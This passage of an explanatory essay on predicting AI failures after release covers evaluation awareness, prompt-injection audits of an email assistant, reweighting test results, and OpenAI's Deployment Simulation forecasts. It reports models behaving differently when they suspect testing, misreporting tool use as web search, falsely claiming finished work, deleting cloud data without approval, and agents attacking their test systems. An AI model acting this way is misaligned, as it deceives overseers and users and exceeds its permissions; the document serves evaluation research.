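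To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues did something close to this in 2025 by altering a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), which made its outputs more like those in real use. Outside auditors of closed models cannot alter activations.

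### Suspicion when the test is an attack

Most of this research examines a model's own conduct, such as whether it cheats or resists shutdown when it has the chance. A model that suspects it is being watched has a reason to behave well, so suspicion tends to make these results look too good. In tests of resistance to an outside attacker, however, the auditor partly wants the model to be suspicious. An email assistant, for example, should find it suspicious when a delivery notice includes a request for a contract.

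Measures of suspicion do not always separate a model that suspects a test from one that suspects an attack. Souly and colleagues' main count includes remarks about both a possible test and a possible social engineering attack. Suspecting an attack would be a sign of good security in the email assistant, and the same message should make it suspicious in real use. But if the assistant became wary only because the mailbox looked fake, it would be less wary with a real customer's mail, and the audit would overstate its resistance.

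Suspicion can also make a model less careful. An assistant that decides the mailbox is a simulation might forward the contract because it thinks nobody can be harmed, and the audit would then understate its resistance to real attacks. But if the assistant could also mistake a real attack for a test, the failure would be genuine. Petri's scoring rules can hide such a failure, because once a target says it believes it is in a role-play, its later behaviour can score no more than 4 out of 10 for concern. This cap is reasonable when the auditor wants to learn about the model's intentions, but it is a poor rule for a security test, because forwarding a real contract would leak it whatever the model believed.

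Making attack logs look more realistic to a model can also make them less like real attacks. Critique refinement removes open harmful intent and direct pressure, but most of the instructions recorded on real web pages were blunt commands. Of the three models that Ahlqvist and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5.5 was the most compliant with openly harmful requests, so refining the audits removed some of the requests most likely to succeed against it.

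For the email assistant, the auditor can therefore make the mailbox more realistic and leave the attack as the threat model describes it. He can also measure the effect of suspicion by sending the same attack messages to a crude mailbox and to one filled with real mail from consenting customers. If the success rates differ, the assistant is reacting to the mailbox, and the rate with real mail is the better estimate for customers.

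## Whether test results predict failures after release

Testing in a realistic mailbox gives the auditor a more accurate success rate for the attacks he chose to send, but the email company's customers will receive other attacks, in other proportions. To predict how often the assistant will fail after release, the auditor has to adjust for that difference or start from real traffic.

### From the test mix to the field mix

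The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each attack type, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose the auditor has tested the assistant with blunt commands, encoded instructions and messages tailored to the customer, and somehow knows how common each will be after release.

| Type of attack | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
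| Blunt commands | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| Encoded instructions | 1% | 30% | 5% |
| Tailored messages | 20% | 20% | 85% |
| Expected failure rate, all types | | 5.3% | 17.25% |

The audit reports a 5.3% failure rate, but the assistant will fail against 17.25% of real attacks. The auditor can calculate the higher figure from existing logs by reweighting the results, so that each type of attack counts according to its share of real attacks instead of its share of the test runs. If the auditor made 1,000 independent runs, only 200 of them used tailored messages. Those 200 determine almost the whole reweighted estimate, so the margin of error grows from about 1.3 percentage points to 4.7.

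Reweighting cannot give a failure rate for a type of attack that nobody tested. Suppose instructions hidden in images make up 10% of real attacks, and the shares of the tested types shrink in proportion. The tested types then contribute about 15.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The image attacks add nothing if the assistant resists all of them and 10 points if it resists none. The auditor knows only that the overall rate is between about 15.5% and 25.5%, and more runs of the tested types would not narrow that range.

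The calculation can also fail for types the auditor did test. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives two conditions for reweighting: the test must cover everything that occurs in the field, and outcomes within each type must be the same in the test as in the field. Tailored messages may fool the assistant 20% of the time when an attack-writing model produces them, but 50% of the time when they come from a thief who has practised on his own account. The real failure rate would then be 42.75%, even though the auditor had the share of every type right. The estimate would also be wrong if the company changed the assistant's tools after the audit, or if the model behaved more safely in tests.

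*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) demonstrates the problem using a program that predicts which customers will cancel a service. Reweighting estimated the program's performance accurately when only the mix of customers changed. It did worse than the study's baseline when a data fault altered the customers' recorded activity but not their behaviour. The program's inputs alone do not show which kind of change has happened, so an email company that sees more tailored messages cannot assume that only the mix of messages has changed.

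*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate after release unless some assumption links the test to real use. Failures could be concentrated in inputs that the test rarely includes. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries.

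That gap is unsurprising, since most real users were not attacking anything. Kaur concedes that an adversarial test could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real adversarial traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

### How Deployment Simulation works

A developer whose earlier model is already in use can run the new model on a random sample of real conversations instead of estimating the mix. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, called Deployment Simulation, developed at OpenAI.

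They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished work it has not done. They use the share of replies in each category as the forecast.

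After the release, the team runs the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compares the resulting rate with the one from the simulation. The judge's errors affect both rates, so the comparison shows how well the simulation matches real use according to the judge's labels, but not whether either rate is correct.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered the main forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

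### Forecasts and outcomes

The team compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real user prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor did, the test predicts that such failures will become more common in use. The team also compared the simulation with the assumption that nothing would change.

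| Comparison | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, prohibited content, changes of at least 1.5 times | 13 | Simulation right in 12, Challenging Prompts in 7 |
| Direction of change, prohibited content, all changes | 27 | Simulation right in 20, Challenging Prompts in 16 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, against estimates from Challenging Prompts | 9 | Simulation closer in 6 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, against no change | 20 | Simulation closer in 11 |
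| The same, changes of at least 1.5 times | 11 | Simulation closer in 8 |
| The same, smaller changes | 9 | Simulation closer in 3 |

The totals of 12 correct predictions for the simulation and 7 for Challenging Prompts combine three releases. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where every model passed every prompt and the test therefore predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation had a smaller advantage, with nine correct predictions against seven. The inability of Challenging Prompts to detect changes in extremist content is still a real defect, since the rate of that content rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

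Looking only at categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 also makes the simulation look better against a forecast of no change, because that forecast must be wrong by at least that factor in each of them. Nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an improvement).

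The evidence that it beat the estimates from Challenging Prompts is also weak. The final analysis gave p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues do not call this result confirmatory because they corrected an error in the competing estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before the release gave p = 0.13.

Most forecasts were roughly the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change.

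The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 introduced *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. An automated audit of the simulated replies would have found the behaviour before release. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so it provides little evidence of how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

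### Errors from the simulated environment

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, about a third of the real rate.

To find the cause of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 respond again in real conversations it had already had. The openings were the same as in real use, so any systematic differences in the results had to come from the simulated environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was sampling software that differed from the software serving real users, and says it has since fixed this.

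Tools are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent depends on files and network services that constantly change, and giving an unreleased model access to the live versions would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tool results, as Petri does. They gave the second model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

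In a trial based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, this help raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These rates are not comparable with those for Petri, because both logs in this trial began with the same genuine session and the judge compared only the final turns.

OpenAI has since used the method for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.5's existing traffic was off by a median factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misconduct in ChatGPT. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it made before releasing GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. In a less formal comparison, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious unwanted actions in OpenAI's own coding work, such as deleting cloud data without approval,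 and monitoring of the model's internal use found increases of similar size.

### Awareness of tests, and the users left out

Tests that start from real conversations contain few signs that they are tests. Williams and colleagues compared real and simulated GPT-5.2 conversations with six groups of ordinary tests.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log classified as a test by a separate GPT-5.2 | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
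| Reasoning states that the model is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how the model is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Simulation closely matches real use partly because everything before the last reply is real. Some of the ordinary tests, such as mathematics competition questions and standard programming exercises, were also easy to recognise, and the classifier relied mostly on obvious features like an exam format. None of the six groups tested resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injections, so the figures do not show how artificial a generated attack looks.

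The sample probably contains fewer determined attackers than OpenAI's traffic as a whole. It includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, Enterprise accounts, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Someone planning a crime has a reason to choose a temporary chat or withhold permission, and an automated attacker would normally use the API. If the email company had built its assistant on the API, its customers' traffic would be missing too.

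### What the comparison says about generated attacks

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that "standard tests" predicted the direction of change only 54% of the time. That term is too broad, because the 54% figure comes from one test, Challenging Prompts, and real users wrote its prompts without an attacker model. The study therefore shows that a random sample of real conversations probably predicts changes better than a sample selected for past failures. It did not measure the predictive accuracy of generated attacks.

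The study also measured a different outcome than the email audit did. It counted misbehaviour in everyday use, most of which, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, needs no attacker. Some of the users who obtained prohibited content were presumably trying to break the rules, but the study did not identify them or count their attempts.

The method would also be poor at predicting how a new model responds to an adaptive attacker. Suppose a user gradually overcame GPT-5.2's refusals over ten messages. The simulation would give GPT-5.4 those ten messages, along with GPT-5.2's replies, and record one new answer. A real attacker would read GPT-5.4's refusals and try something else. The team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that was a preliminary experiment on general traffic, where few users behave this way.

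Generated attacks may still share the main weakness of Challenging Prompts, because developers often select attacks that worked on older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these jailbreaks than Astra did, which OpenAI says is to be expected given how it built the set. It adds that these scores are "not representative of performance on real production traffic".

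### Rare and severe failures

OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial evaluations, red teaming and targeted analysis of rare risks. In its experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

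Successful attacks on the email assistant could easily be that rare. If one message in 100,000 carries a planted instruction and 5% of those succeed, the assistant leaks something once in two million messages. A simulation with a million real messages would contain about ten attacks and probably show no leak. The company could use it to estimate how often the assistant misreads an invoice, but not to determine whether a thief could steal a contract.

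Stress tests can find such failures because they concentrate on situations where a failure is likely. Kaur gives an example with invented figures, in which a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 from a fixed set and the acceptable model on one in 2,000, testers would need about 4,400 results without a failure to get as much evidence.

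A campaign's failure to break a model is little evidence of whether that model is acceptable or unsafe if the campaign breaks acceptable models almost as often as unsafe ones. A high attack success rate is not enough to show that a campaign is a useful test. Kaur recommends trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability and publishing how often it succeeds, which developers almost never do. An attacker who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial.

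Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A developer could sample more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correct the failure rate for the oversampling. The correction is again a reweighting, but the developer knows the shares from its own traffic. This method would still miss failures that depend on a tool or ability that users of the older model never had.

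### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors usually cannot run the simulation on recent traffic, because AI companies keep their users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and compared the results with real ChatGPT use. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

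This result is better than one would expect from such old conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Even so, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but too rough to tell whether a release has doubled a particular risk.

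Outside auditors also rarely see a model's full reasoning, which the judge used to detect misconduct. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning from the judge, the average error for the misconduct categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for one category, in which the model presents uncertain information as certain.

Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for failures connected with tools and long tasks. For six such categories, including false claims about tool results, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains no inboxes and almost none of the tool use on which the email assistant depends, so the assistant's auditor would gain little from it.

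Outside auditors would find it harder to measure these errors, which Sheahan and Carroll could do only because they had OpenAI's private data. WildChat also came from users of older OpenAI models, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether it predicts the behavior of other developers' models equally well. They encourage other laboratories to check public datasets against their own traffic, which would let outsiders judge how far to trust the datasets without seeing private conversations.

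### Generated tests compared with ordinary use

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which uses generated tests. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models, although the two tests are very different.

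On an optimistic reading, Petri's artificial scenarios measure something that also matters in everyday use. Sheahan and Carroll caution that common faults, such as invented facts or excessive compliance, may dominate Petri's overall score, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about the rare, severe failures that Petri was designed to find. They do not know which reading is right. Both measures also showed a similar trend over time, so some of the agreement may reflect the models' release dates.

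### No check against later attacks

No published study appears to have compared a product's results on generated attacks with the attacks that later succeeded against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more generally that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Those errors arose in normal use, not from attacks.

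Some tests are built after an incident has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then built a test in which a model working on very difficult hacking exercises could instead attack part of the surrounding test system. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards mounted a substantial attack of this kind in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test reproduces a known weakness in the older model. OpenAI says Astra's result does not establish that it would respect every limit in real use.

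The email company could attempt the missing check itself. Before launch, it would forecast the success rate for each type of attack, and afterwards it would apply the same definition of success to real attacks. Suppose it forecasts that 17.25% of attacks will succeed, and in the first year it finds 40 attacks, seven of which succeeded. The observed rate, 17.5%, is close to the forecast, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The company would also have counted only the attacks it noticed. If its scanner missed ten more successful ones, the rate among all 50 would be 34%, about twice the forecast.
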